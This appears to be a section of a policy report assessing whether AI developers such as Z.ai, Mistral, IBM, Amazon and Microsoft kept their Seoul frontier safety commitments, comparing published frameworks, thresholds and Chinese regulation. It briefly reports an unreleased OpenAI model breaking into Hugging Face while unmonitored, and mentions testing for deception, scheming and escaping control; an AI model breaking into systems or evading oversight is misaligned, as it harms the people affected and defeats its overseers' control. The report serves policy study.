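In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute sent the nine companies a survey about their safety practices. Z.ai answered it, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and xAI did not. Z.ai's answers are the best public source on its safety practices, but the institute could not check them.

On the Seoul commitments, Z.ai chose the survey option "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". The "yet" is the survey's standard wording, so it doesn't show that Z.ai plans to publish one. Z.ai also said it has an internal plan for keeping artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of work, safe and controllable. It said it had not published the plan because the field is changing quickly and "there are still many uncertainties surrounding the relevant solutions". That is a weak reason, because the pledge expects companies to revise their approach as they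 learn, and xAI met the deadline with a draft full of placeholders.

Z.ai's answers on emergencies are its strongest. It ticked all five measures on the institute's list:

- It can return a released model to an earlier version worldwide within twelve hours.
- It can quickly tighten safeguards or switch off abilities such as web browsing.
- It has held a full live drill in the past year.
- It has a written response plan with a named commander and a round-the-clock rota.
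- It has 24-hour contacts at government agencies for particular risks, such as biological or cyber threats.

Z.ai also reports controls on its own staff's use of its models that go beyond what the Seoul commitments call for. It says it logs every input and output for at least 30 days, analyses all internal use for abnormal activity, and monitors suspicious outputs live. Its rules for internal use are looser than those for public release, but they cover scheming, hacking and AI research.

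Its testing looks weaker. Z.ai commissioned no independent organisation to test its most capable model for dangerous abilities before release. It did use the demanding method of training a model further on a dangerous task to find out how good it could become, but only for deception and autonomous behaviour, not for biology, chemistry or hacking. Z.ai admitted that no outsider tested the model, which partly meets paragraph VIII of the pledge, since that paragraph asks only for an explanation.

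In its survey answers, Z.ai reported a formal written policy of promptly notifying regulators if tests show that a model exceeds its "unacceptable-risk" threshold, which the survey defines as a level of risk that bars deployment under the company's own safety framework. Z.ai may therefore have an unpublished framework for deciding when to withhold a model, in which case it could keep much of its promise by publishing the relevant pages. Or it may have been describing reports that Chinese regulators already expect, on matters that have little to do with catastrophes. OpenAI, whose published framework is far more detailed, told the institute that it has no written requirement to notify any outside body.

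Z.ai said its safety team, the Safety Center, had "10+" technical staff. It described the team's work as immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks and building classifiers that screen requests. The institute also asked about longer-term research, and Z.ai listed none. The institute counted no technical papers relevant to extreme risks from Z.ai through the end of May 2026, compared with four from Alibaba Cloud and 46 from Anthropic. A team that size may be enough to filter a chatbot, but it would struggle to run the tests and safeguards that a serious framework requires.

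The reports Z.ai publishes with its models add little. The institute found no details of tests for biological or chemical dangers in the company's material on GLM-5, the model it assessed. Z.ai does report that GLM-5 scored 43.2 per cent on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software, but it presents the score as a measure of ability and draws no conclusion about risk. Anthropic, by contrast, used the same benchmark to assess the cyber risk of Claude Opus 4.7. A framework would have made clear what Z.ai's score meant for safety, because the company would have had to decide in advance what score called for stronger safeguards.

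In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, published tests of fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series. According to Zhang and colleagues, it rated two of the models high risk, and one of its concerns was how often people without professional skills could obtain complete attack code. Zhang and colleagues do not name the two models.

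Z.ai can't easily argue that severe risks are too speculative to plan for. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed an October 2025 open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The institute found no other signatory among the leaders of the nine companies. The industry-wide ban Zhang endorsed is far more drastic than the limits Z.ai promised to write down for itself.

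### The Chinese commitments of December 2024

Z.ai has also signed a domestic pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, accepted the commitments in December 2024. China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the industry ministry, led the effort, and CAICT announced it. The sponsors updated the text in July 2025, when five more companies signed.

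These commitments are voluntary, like the Seoul pledge, but the ministry's backing gives them extra weight. Singer pointed out that the alliance has influenced regulation before. In 2019 and 2020 its working groups drew up recommendations and an industry pledge that became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

Singer thought the Seoul text had directly inspired the new commitments because the two were so similar, with some identical wording. The table compares the two texts paragraph by paragraph, using the 2024 passages that Singer and Zhang et al. describe and the updated passages that the Future of Life Institute quotes.

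| Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments | Match |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Assess safety before release and keep testing throughout the model's life, including adversarial tests | Close |
| II. Set and explain thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable | "Proactively define realistic safety risk baselines" (2025) | Weak |
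| III. Explain how safeguards will keep risk below the thresholds | Manage vulnerabilities and other risks, and put them right promptly | Partial, with no link to a threshold |
| IV. Do not develop or deploy a model if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold | None that Singer identifies | Missing |
| V. Keep improving tests, thresholds and safeguards | Test continuously | Partial |
| VI. Assign roles and resources | Build organisational structures for safety | Close |
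| VII. Be transparent about implementation | Disclose safety measures and the model's abilities, uses and limits (2025) | Close |
| VIII. Explain how outsiders take part in assessments | Join international exchanges on assessing and reducing risk (2025) | Weak |

The Chinese text goes further than the Seoul commitments by setting fuller requirements for securing data and infrastructure and by specifically addressing safety in open-source projects, which matters because China's leading developers publish the weights of so many of their models. The 2025 update also asks companies to strengthen their assessment of misuse "in frontier fields". Zhang and colleagues cautiously read this as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse.

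The two texts differ most on thresholds and stopping. Singer described the Seoul commitments as fundamentally about setting red lines and deciding what to do when a model reaches them. He suggested, plausibly, that Beijing may have wanted to signal support for AI after its crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic, and that red lines might have seemed too restrictive.

The 2025 wording on "baselines" narrows the gap slightly, but it does not specify what a baseline measures or what a company must do when a model fails to meet it. In the earlier example, a model helped biology graduates plan the production of a pathogen. Under the Seoul pledge, its developer would have to hold the model back until a safeguard brought the risk below a threshold the developer had set beforehand. Under the Chinese commitments, the developer would have to test the model and deal promptly with the problem,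 but it could decide for itself, after seeing the results, whether the problem was serious enough to delay the release.

Z.ai's signature on the domestic pledge therefore doesn't replace a framework describing its own tests and stopping points. One of the Index's reviewers dismissed the signatures of companies without frameworks as "generic and used only as a reference".

### Do Chinese rules make a framework unnecessary?

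The best defence of the three companies is that China regulates AI by law, so a self-written policy would add little. Western companies wrote their safety frameworks largely because they had no binding rules to follow. A Chinese company that breaks national rules can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of turnover, have its service suspended or removed from app stores, or lose its licence. Even recommended technical standards have practical force, because regulators use them to judge whether a company has obeyed the law. The Future of Life Institute suggested to its reviewers that the scarcity of voluntary commitments in China may partly reflect this difference in regulation.

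How far the defence succeeds depends on what the rules cover. The main binding instrument is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued in 2023. The Measures apply to public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Before release, a provider must register its model and pass a security assessment. It must show that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, respects individual rights, and is adequately transparent and reliable. If the model produces unlawful content, the provider must remove it, retrain the model where necessary and report the matter to the authorities.

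A recommended standard from April 2025 turns these aims into detailed tests across 31 categories of risk, including content safety, discrimination, fair commercial dealing, individual rights and reliable service. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the current rules "primarily target content-level and security-related harms" and largely leave out catastrophic risks. A model could pass by refusing political and discriminatory requests even if nobody had tested whether it helps people make a weapon. The duties also start at public release, whereas the Seoul pledge covers development too.

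The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee and China's computer emergency response centre issued in September 2025, addresses catastrophic risk. It is government guidance and has a different purpose from a company's safety framework. It warns that developers could lose control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and it makes preventing the loss of human control a governance principle. It also recommends regular safety testing, a system for grading risks, and tests of whether a model might escape control. The guidance covers many of the same subjects as Western frameworks, but it is not legally binding.

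Z.ai is therefore bound by the Interim Measures, which do not require tests for catastrophic risks. The Governance Framework covers those risks but is not binding. The institute found that no national regulation or standard explicitly addresses frontier risks or defines a process for assessing them. A draft standard from Shanghai comes closer, listing help with biological or chemical weapons, deception and self-replication as relevant abilities. But its specific testing requirement covers only cyberattacks, and it may never apply to a Beijing company.

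Some specialists in China also consider the existing rules insufficient. Zhang and colleagues, four of whom work at Chinese universities and two elsewhere, recommend that Chinese regulators require tests for catastrophic risks and make leading developers maintain safety frameworks. They think this would fit easily into the country's emergency planning, which already lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. The requirement would be unnecessary if the Interim Measures already did the job.

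The defence is also weak because all three companies knew the existing rules when they promised to do more. The Interim Measures had been in place for nine months when Zhipu signed in Seoul, and for eighteen when MiniMax and 01.AI joined. Chinese law might explain why DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never signed, have no frameworks, but it does little to excuse companies that chose to sign.

In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research body, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework for other developers to adopt. It sets "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and "red lines" that mark unacceptable risk, with detailed thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. The developer adds protection and oversight when a model approaches a yellow line, and may limit further development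 or release if it crosses a red line. The framework appeared too late for the Paris summit, but Z.ai could have adapted it in the eleven months before the institute stopped collecting evidence.

### Is "complete passivity" fair?

The Index's reviewers described deferring entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. The institute repeated the phrase in its recommendations to Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, so it was criticizing an approach the three companies shared. The institute also gave Z.ai one of its lowest overall grades.

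The phrase is close to the truth about Z.ai's public position but goes too far as a description of everything the company does. Z.ai has published no thresholds, no strategy for advanced AI and no research on extreme risks, and the reviewers thought its grade for safety frameworks mostly reflected Chinese regulation. But if its survey answers are accurate, it has tested a model for deception and monitored its own staff's use for signs of misbehaviour, which a passive company would not do. The same institute credited it with "meaningful incident-response infrastructure" and called it more transparent than its Chinese peers.

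Z.ai could resolve much of the disagreement by publishing the internal threshold and the plan for advanced AI that it says it has. This would show whether the reviewers underrated the company because of its secrecy or rated it correctly.

The company's secrecy is common in China. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results. They also mention reports that DeepSeek has tested its models for self-replication and hacking without releasing the findings. Private testing may make a model safer, but governments and rival companies cannot rely on results they have not seen.

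### What the three companies still owe

Z.ai clearly missed the deadline. Like the other original signatories, it had nearly nine months to prepare a framework, but more than a year after the deadline it still hadn't published one. MiniMax and 01.AI deserve more leeway because they signed three days before the summit. With as much time as the original sixteen, they would have had until the end of October 2025, and they missed that date too.

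There is no framework document whose content can be judged. Z.ai's survey answers cover some subjects in the pledge, including testing, staff and incident response, but they lack the elements that make a framework useful to outsiders, such as thresholds and a rule for stopping. Even good survey answers also don't commit a company to anything the following year.

Conduct is harder to assess, because nobody can check whether a company follows a framework it has not published. Some of the commitments, though, apply even without a published framework. Z.ai reports that it has made a team responsible for safety, as paragraph VI requires, and that it evaluates its models. It has done little to meet paragraph VII, since the public can't examine the tests behind its releases. The reviews that cover MiniMax and 01.AI establish only that both companies signed the commitments and did not publish a framework,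 which is not enough to judge their internal practices.

MiniMax could still keep its promise late by publishing a short framework suited to the models it builds. A short framework would be harder to justify for Z.ai. The institute chose the nine companies in its Index, including Z.ai, mainly because they had deployed some of the most capable models available, so Z.ai would struggle to argue that the pledge's definition of "frontier AI" excludes it.

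If 01.AI no longer trains leading models, most of the pledge doesn't apply to it, and a detailed plan for dangerous systems it doesn't intend to build would be pointless. But the pledge covers deploying models as well as developing them. If 01.AI adapts another company's leading model and sells the result, it should still assess that product before release, because its changes could weaken the original safeguards. It would also still be responsible for warning users about any serious danger it discovered in its older models.

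01.AI owes the public at least an explanation, since signatories promised to give reasons when their approach changes. One page would be enough to say that the company has stopped training leading models, explain how it checks the models it still sells, and commit to publishing a full framework before it resumes that training.

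## Mistral, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, IBM and Samsung

Mistral released its largest model yet in October 2026 and has been raising money to train bigger ones, so it cannot excuse itself, as 01.AI perhaps can, by saying it no longer trains leading models. The French company is one of six original signatories, including Zhipu AI, without a document that METR counts as a framework for severe risks. IBM and Samsung each published something else instead. Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government-backed research centre in Abu Dhabi, published nothing, and both may have stopped trying to build the most advanced models.

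### Is Mistral Large 4 a frontier model?

Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026. The model has a trillion parameters, about 49 billion of them active at a time, and Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia processors in its own European data centres. By 29 October anyone could download the weights, according to Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026).

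The pledge covers models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, and Large 4 falls somewhat short of them in general ability. In a blind comparison that Mistral ran with the data company Surge AI, professional annotators rated Large 4's coding 3.74 out of 5, ahead of three Chinese models but behind Claude Opus 5, at 4.22. On a strict reading, Mistral could say the pledge does not apply to it.

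On hacking, by contrast, Mistral reports that Large 4 ranks among the top five models in the world on an independent index of how well models find and fix security flaws. It solved 93 per cent of the challenges in Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from security competitions. On a test in which a model must reproduce a real vulnerability and then patch it, Large 4 scored 82 per cent, the highest of any model.

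Mistral attributes that last result partly to refusals by rival models. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score close to zero on the test because they refuse the task, so the ranking does not prove that Large 4 is better at hacking. For a safety framework, though, the difference in refusals makes Large 4 more of a concern, because users can get the help from it.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has also made it hard for the company to claim that it is exempt because it is too far behind. In a September interview he called the American laboratories' lead "not extremely large" and said he expected Mistral's next generation of models to narrow it "very significantly". Mistral does not appear to have argued publicly that it is exempt.

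### Mistral's view of frontier risk

Mensch gave that interview to CNBC on 29 September 2026, a day after OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet the company's safety standards. He said the American debate about AI safety had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) also reported that Mistral had no plans to slow the development of its advanced models.

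Mensch said that agents with many tools "can go and do things that you do not expect", that companies need systems to contain them, and that Mistral supplies its business customers with monitoring. He seems to think the danger comes mostly from careless operation. In 2023, during negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, he similarly argued for regulating products rather than the underlying models. Mistral's defence work is consistent with this view, since the Future of Life Institute found that the company builds military applications while disclaiming responsibility for how customers deploy them.

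The charge of negligence has some merit, since nobody was monitoring OpenAI's unreleased model when it broke into Hugging Face. But this is a reason to publish a framework, in which a developer commits to a level of monitoring and says what it will do if it can't provide it. Mensch's remedy also depends on the customer, because people who download Large 4 can run it without Mistral's monitoring. And monitoring agents for accidents does little about a user who wants the model to cause harm.

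The institute's July 2026 Index was harsher on Mistral, concluding that its leaders consistently downplay frontier risk, at times dismiss it, and offer no strategy for keeping advanced AI under control. Mistral had not answered the institute's survey, so the reviewers relied on public material. "Dismiss" seems too strong for the later September interview, but the rest of the criticism still holds. Mensch named no capability that would lead Mistral to withhold a model.

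### What Mistral has disclosed about testing

The most detailed outside check of Mistral's disclosures covers an earlier model, Medium 3, from May 2025. The *Mistral Transparency Report*, from CRFM, a Stanford University centre that studies large AI models, gave the company no points for disclosure of the risks it considered, the results of any risk evaluation, outside testing before release, or risk thresholds. A company can earn the thresholds point by saying it has none, so Mistral's zero means that the researchers found no statement either way. The report did credit Mistral for describing how it protects its model weights from theft.

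Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* presents a small open-weight classifier for detecting harmful content, which other developers can add to their products. The classifier is a safeguard in the pledge's sense, but it is optional, and Mistral has not tied it to any level of danger in its own models.

Mistral has made firmer promises on one subject, child sexual abuse. Its *Child abuse prevention* commits the company to a set of principles against the use of generative AI for such abuse. According to the Stanford researchers, these include stress-testing its models throughout development and using the results in further training. Paragraph I of the Seoul commitments describes much the same procedure for severe risks, so Mistral is evidently able to write a commitment of this kind.

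A May 2025 test of two of Mistral's image-and-text models, Pixtral Large and Pixtral 12B, cast doubt on both kinds of safeguard. Euronews (2025) reported that Pixtral Large was 60 times more vulnerable to producing child sexual exploitation material than OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and that the two Mistral models were 18 to 40 times more likely than rivals to produce dangerous chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information. The study came from a company that sells AI safety services, and its ratios don't show whether the answers would have helped anyone build a weapon. But they suggest that Mistral's refusal training lagged far behind its competitors' three months after its framework was due.

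Mistral did more before it released the weights of Large 4. During October, security specialists, vetted partners and state authorities looked for weaknesses in a version of the model with reduced moderation and expanded hacking abilities. This is a sensible way to estimate what an attacker could do, and it counts in Mistral's favour under paragraphs I and VIII of the pledge, which cover assessing models before deployment and involving outsiders.

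However, on 6 October, before the tests were over, Mistral said that it would publish the weights by the end of the month and test the model "until then". It attached no condition to the date. Mistral could have written beforehand that it would withhold the weights if testers could use the model to take over a well-defended network in more than one attempt in ten. If they had then succeeded in three, it would have had to keep the model on its own servers, where it can filter requests and cut off users. Without such a rule, the company could get the same result and publish the weights anyway, and the public would have no way of knowing.

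Mistral justifies releasing the model by arguing that refusals hurt defenders. A security team often has to prove that a flaw is real before it can fix it, but closed models refuse to help with that proof, and a team that loses access to its model during an attack is in serious trouble. Attackers, meanwhile, get around the refusals with jailbreaks. These are real problems, but open weights also let attackers skip the jailbreak. OpenAI addressed this with Astra by first limiting the most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers, and Mistral had a similar arrangement with its own partners in October.

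Mistral could also argue that Large 4 added little danger because comparable open models already existed. It claims a wide cybersecurity lead only over open-weight models from outside China, which suggests that Chinese models are close to Large 4 or ahead of it. The argument may be correct, but Mistral has not made it in a testable form, with a stated baseline and evidence about what attackers can already do.

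### Would an unpublished framework count?

No Mistral framework appears to be public as of early December 2026, but the company may well have one. It signed the EU's code of practice, under which developers of the most advanced models write a framework and give it to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for such models. No account of what Mistral has sent to the AI Office appears to be public either.

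A confidential document would not keep the Seoul promise, because the companies undertook to demonstrate what they had done "by publishing a safety framework". Paragraph VII lets them share sensitive details only with governments, which covers a redacted framework, but it would make no sense for it to let a company withhold the whole document. Sending the document to Brussels would not inform the right governments either, since Mistral made its promise to the United Kingdom and South Korea, which are not in the EU. Any document written for the code would also have missed the deadline, because the code did not exist until July 2025.

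Publication is meant to let outsiders compare a company's rules with its behaviour, as they could when xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 failed the company's honesty threshold. If Mistral kept its framework confidential, the AI Office might notice such a failure, but customers, researchers and other governments would not. A private framework could still make Mistral's models safer, and the company would deserve credit for following one.

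Mistral could easily publish a safety framework on its website, which already has an "AI governance hub". AIAL's *Ministral 3 3B*, which evaluates one of Mistral's training data summaries, notes that the company posts them there. For now, the Index's comparison of company frameworks lists only the Seoul commitments in Mistral's column.

### What IBM and Samsung published instead

IBM and Samsung at least responded to the pledge in writing. METR describes IBM's document as a summary of the company's existing AI governance practices and Samsung's as a safety framework for on-device AI, meaning models small enough to run on a phone or an appliance. Based on METR's descriptions, the table compares the two documents with the pledge's three central paragraphs.

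| Seoul commitments | IBM | Samsung |
|---|---|---|
| II. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable | Missing | Missing for any model that runs on a server |
| III. Explain how safeguards will keep risk below the thresholds | General governance, with no threshold to link it to | On-device models only |
| IV. Do not develop or deploy a model if no safeguard is enough | Missing | Missing for any model that runs on a server |

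IBM's missing thresholds matter most, because paragraphs III and IV depend on them. In the earlier example of a model that helps biology graduates plan the production of a pathogen, IBM's reviewers might well notice the problem and stop the release. But IBM has not published what result would be too dangerous, and nothing would stop a manager from overruling the reviewers after the results came in.

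IBM is generally open about its models. It scored 95 out of 100 in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the highest mark in the index's three editions, while Mistral's score fell by 37 points from the previous year. The index covers many subjects, most of them unrelated to severe risks, such as training data and energy use. IBM's Granite models of 2024 and 2025 were small, with at most a few tens of billions of parameters, so it could have written a short framework explaining why they fall below any sensible threshold and what would change that.

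Samsung's choice to limit its framework to on-device AI is easier to understand. The company puts AI into many phones and appliances, and a model that fits on a phone is much less likely to help with a biological weapon than one that runs in a data centre. But in November 2024 Samsung announced a second generation of its Gauss models in three sizes, with only the smallest aimed at devices. The framework does not cover the larger two, where a severe risk would appear first.

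IBM and Samsung therefore published documents that may be useful for their own purposes but leave out what distinguishes a safety framework from ordinary corporate governance. This is a smaller failing than Mistral's, because neither company had a model near the frontier when the documents appeared. Neither gave that as its reason, though doing so would have made the failing smaller still.

### Have Inflection and TII left the frontier?

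Of the five signatories in this section, Inflection has the most credible claim to have stopped building frontier models. In March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three co-founders and most of its staff. Inflection had just released a model that it said came close to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, but most of the people who built that model had left by the time the company signed the commitments.

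The company turned to selling AI systems to businesses. It released new models for them in October 2024, and a month later its chief executive, Sean White, told the news site TechCrunch that Inflection was no longer trying to compete on the next generation of models. The pledge had therefore probably stopped requiring a full framework from Inflection by the Paris summit, when one was due. But White was talking about business strategy, and Inflection does not appear to have told the two governments or the public that it considered the commitment closed, although the signatories had promised to explain such changes. Like 01.AI, it would still have to assess any leading model that it adapts and sells.

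TII has a weaker claim because it kept training models from scratch and publishing their weights. Its Falcon 180B was one of the largest open models when it was released in September 2023. In the year after the pledge, TII released much smaller models, Falcon 3 in December 2024 with up to 10 billion parameters and Falcon-H1 in May 2025 with up to 34 billion. Size is only a rough guide to ability because small models improve quickly, but these were designed for modest hardware and were well behind the leading models.

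TII could therefore reasonably say that it no longer develops frontier AI, but it does not seem to have done so. G42, another Abu Dhabi signatory, did publish a framework. Like 01.AI, TII should publish a short statement that it has stopped developing frontier AI and will publish a full framework before it resumes. Otherwise, it should publish a short framework for the models it still builds.

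## Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Cohere, G42, Naver and Magic

Besides xAI and Meta, seven signatories published safety frameworks after May 2024. Amazon and Microsoft train their own models and sell other companies' models through their cloud services. Cohere, a Canadian company, sells language models to businesses. G42 is an Abu Dhabi technology group, and Naver runs South Korea's largest search engine. Nvidia and Magic were late signatories. METR checked all seven frameworks against the same list, so they can be compared.

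### METR's nine elements

METR drew up the list in August 2024 from what the three early publishers' frameworks had in common, then looked for the same elements in later documents:

1. Capability thresholds: levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without new safeguards.
2. Model weight security: protection against theft of the weights.
3. Deployment mitigations: limits on a released model that prevent misuse of its dangerous abilities.
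4. Conditions for halting deployment.
5. Conditions for halting development.
6. Full capability elicitation: testing that tries to bring out everything a model can do.
7. Timing and frequency of evaluations.
8. Accountability: oversight, inside and outside the company, of whether it follows the framework.
9. A process for updating the framework.

The table follows METR's December 2025 findings except in four places marked "Partly", a verdict that METR does not give. Three of these are elements that METR had found missing from Nvidia's and Cohere's documents in March 2025. METR lists the documents under the same titles both times, so it may have read them more generously the second time. The fourth is Magic's thresholds, which the company calls "illustrative".

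| Element | Amazon | Microsoft | G42 | Magic | Naver | Nvidia | Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Model weight security | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deployment mitigations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Halting deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Halting development | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No |
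| Capability elicitation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Timing of evaluations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Accountability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Updates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All seven companies promise to update their frameworks, which commits them to little. Only two of them, G42 and Microsoft, set conditions for halting both development and deployment, as paragraph IV of the Seoul pledge requires.

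The list is biased because it measures how closely a document resembles those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also does not measure quality, which reviewers such as the non-profit SaferAI have tried to score. Magic's thresholds are only "illustrative", but one gives a figure, treating a model as dangerous if it cuts a malicious expert's cost of finding new software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure by at least a factor of ten. G42's cyber threshold gets full credit but refers only to automating powerful operations that "could cause critical damage".

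The next table gives the risks each framework covers and, where there is one, its threshold for biological weapons.

| Company | Risk areas | Threshold for biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research | Expert-level, interactive instruction that would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a weapon |
| Microsoft | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy; since 2026, loss of control and harmful manipulation | "High" in 2025: meaningful help for a person with a science education to make and deliver a known weapon, or for a PhD-level expert to do so with a novel one |
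| G42 | Biological threats; cyberattacks | Enables a person with only introductory biology to develop a weapon, or helps design much more damaging ones |
| Magic | Cyberattacks; AI research; self-replication; potentially biological weapons | Guidance with which a non-expert can make a viable pandemic agent, or an expert a novel threat |
| Naver | Loss of control; misuse, such as biochemical weapons | None |
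| Nvidia | Cyberattacks; CBRN weapons; persuasion and manipulation; unlawful discrimination at scale | None |
| Cohere | Malicious use, such as malware and child sexual exploitation; harmful outputs, such as illegal discrimination and insecure code | None |

Naver was the first of the seven to publish a framework, in June 2024. The framework includes conditions for withholding a model and a schedule for testing, but no thresholds, so nobody can tell in advance which test result would trigger those conditions. Naver also has not committed to protecting its model weights.

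Magic, by contrast, has conditions for halting development but none for halting deployment, so a model could stay on sale while work on its successor stopped. But it promises to build detailed tests for each danger before it deploys a frontier coding model.

### Amazon's high thresholds

Amazon published its framework as part of the Paris summit and tied it explicitly to the Seoul commitments. It first runs a "maximal capability evaluation" to measure the most a model can do, then a "safeguards evaluation" to check whether the protections work. If a model crosses a threshold, the testing team reports this to the senior vice-president for model development, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leaders must approve the safeguards and make the final decision on release. Amazon will not release the model until the safeguards are adequate, but it does not promise to stop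 developing it.

The thresholds are very high. A model crosses the biological weapons threshold only if it enables a non-expert to "reliably" make and use a weapon. It crosses the AI research threshold only if it replaces human researchers and fully automates the creation of models that pose severe risks. OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI research is far lower, requiring only as much help as each OpenAI researcher would get from a capable mid-career engineer working as their assistant.

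Amazon also counts only the help a model gives beyond "other publicly available research or tools". Its example of such a tool is internet search, but the phrase could also cover a rival's chatbot. Meta's 2025 framework had the same gap, which Meta closed in 2026.

### Microsoft's ratings and its 2026 revision

Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2025), the company first screens its most advanced models with benchmarks of general abilities such as reasoning and software engineering. Any model that shows frontier abilities then gets a deeper assessment, which rates it low, medium, high or critical for each danger. Microsoft must bring a high or critical model down to medium or lower before release. If it can't, it will pause both development and deployment. The executives responsible for AI governance, "or their delegates", decide whether to release a model based on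 a written case that its benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

A weakness of the deeper assessment is that Microsoft may consider how much the model adds to what is already available, including open-weight models, when deciding its rating. The three early publishers take competitors into account only after a model crosses a threshold, but Microsoft lets them influence whether the model crosses one. A dangerous model could therefore get a medium rating because an equally dangerous one was already free to download.

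Microsoft's is the only one of the seven frameworks with a confirmed revision since 2025. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in February, added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the company's list and changed which models it screens. The first version covered models that Microsoft was building for frontier performance, and any model pre-trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The new one covers models subject to frontier rules under laws such as those of the European Union, California and New York, so its reach would shrink if legislators narrowed those laws. It also covers other companies' models that Microsoft has retrained heavily, which is valuable because Microsoft builds products on models it didn't make.

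Another change loosened the schedule for the deeper assessment. Microsoft had promised to repeat it at least every six months, but now repeats it only after a material change to a model's risk profile. It still runs the initial screening every six months. That should catch a model that has become generally more capable, but could miss a new technique for extracting dangerous help from a model that has hardly changed.

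In 2025 Microsoft involved external experts in its tests "as appropriate". Since 2026, internal experts who are independent of the development team decide when to involve them. Microsoft also promises to disclose the external experts' role "where applicable", which is close to the commitment in paragraph VIII of the pledge.

### Domain-specific risks at Nvidia and Cohere

METR says that Nvidia's and Cohere's frameworks emphasise domain-specific risks "rather than focusing solely on catastrophic risk". These risks depend on how a model is used. For instance, a model might discriminate unlawfully when sorting job applications but would pose no such risk when summarising weather reports.

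Nvidia lists cyberattacks and CBRN weapons as risks, but it makes a model's risk category depend on its intended use and autonomy as well as its capabilities. This approach works for a specialised product but works badly for a general-purpose model whose weights anyone can download, such as Nvidia's Nemotron models, because the user decides what the model is for. The danger is not pressing at present. Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 3.7 per cent on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, while the leading open-weight model scored 77.9.

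Cohere's framework, published in February 2025, focuses on risks to the company's business customers, such as insecure code and illegal discrimination. This makes commercial sense, because those risks are more likely to hurt its customers than a pandemic is. But the Seoul pledge concerns severe risks, so the framework is a borderline case, close to the IBM document that METR left out of its count.

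### One dangerous model under G42's and Cohere's rules

A hypothetical test of a single model can illustrate the difference between G42's and Cohere's frameworks. In the test, forty students who have taken one introductory biology course try to plan the production of a known pathogen. Eight of the twenty who use the model produce a plan that experts consider workable, compared with one of the twenty who don't use it.

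These people fit almost exactly the description in G42's threshold, which covers a model that enables someone with only introductory biology to develop a weapon, for example through detailed advice. G42 could object that a plan is not a weapon, but it would be arguing against its own published wording. If it accepted that the model had crossed the threshold, it would have to add stronger safeguards, and if those failed, its conditions for halting release and development would apply.

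G42 also commits to outside reviews of its compliance, which is more than paragraph VIII requires. A reviewer could ask for the students' results, check whether G42 had treated eight against one as crossing a threshold, and find out whether the safeguards were in place before the release.

Cohere might never run this test on its model, because METR does not list pathogens among the dangers covered by Cohere's framework. If it did, staff might be alarmed by the result and block such requests, or they might decide that business customers are unlikely to make them. Cohere has no threshold and no condition for halting anything, so neither decision would break a rule, and an outside reviewer would have no standard to judge it by.

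Elsewhere in its framework, G42 describes the threshold as the point at which a model "could facilitate" biological threats. That is a much lower bar than the other wording, and many models already on the market might meet it. A reviewer can establish whether G42 ran its tests and acted on them, but would struggle to decide which wording the company should have applied. The review would help outsiders only if G42 published the conclusions.

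### What Amazon and Microsoft have published about their models

In its 2025 framework, Microsoft promised to publish information about its models' evaluations and risk classifications. The promise became more important on 2 June 2026, when the head of Microsoft AI announced seven models developed in-house and a "superintelligence lab" (Suleyman 2026, *Building a hill-climbing machine*). It is unclear whether Microsoft has published a risk classification for any of them. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes broader internal testing, partnerships with government institutes and new documentation templates. These improve the company's process, but outsiders need the ratings of particular models to check whether it is following the framework.

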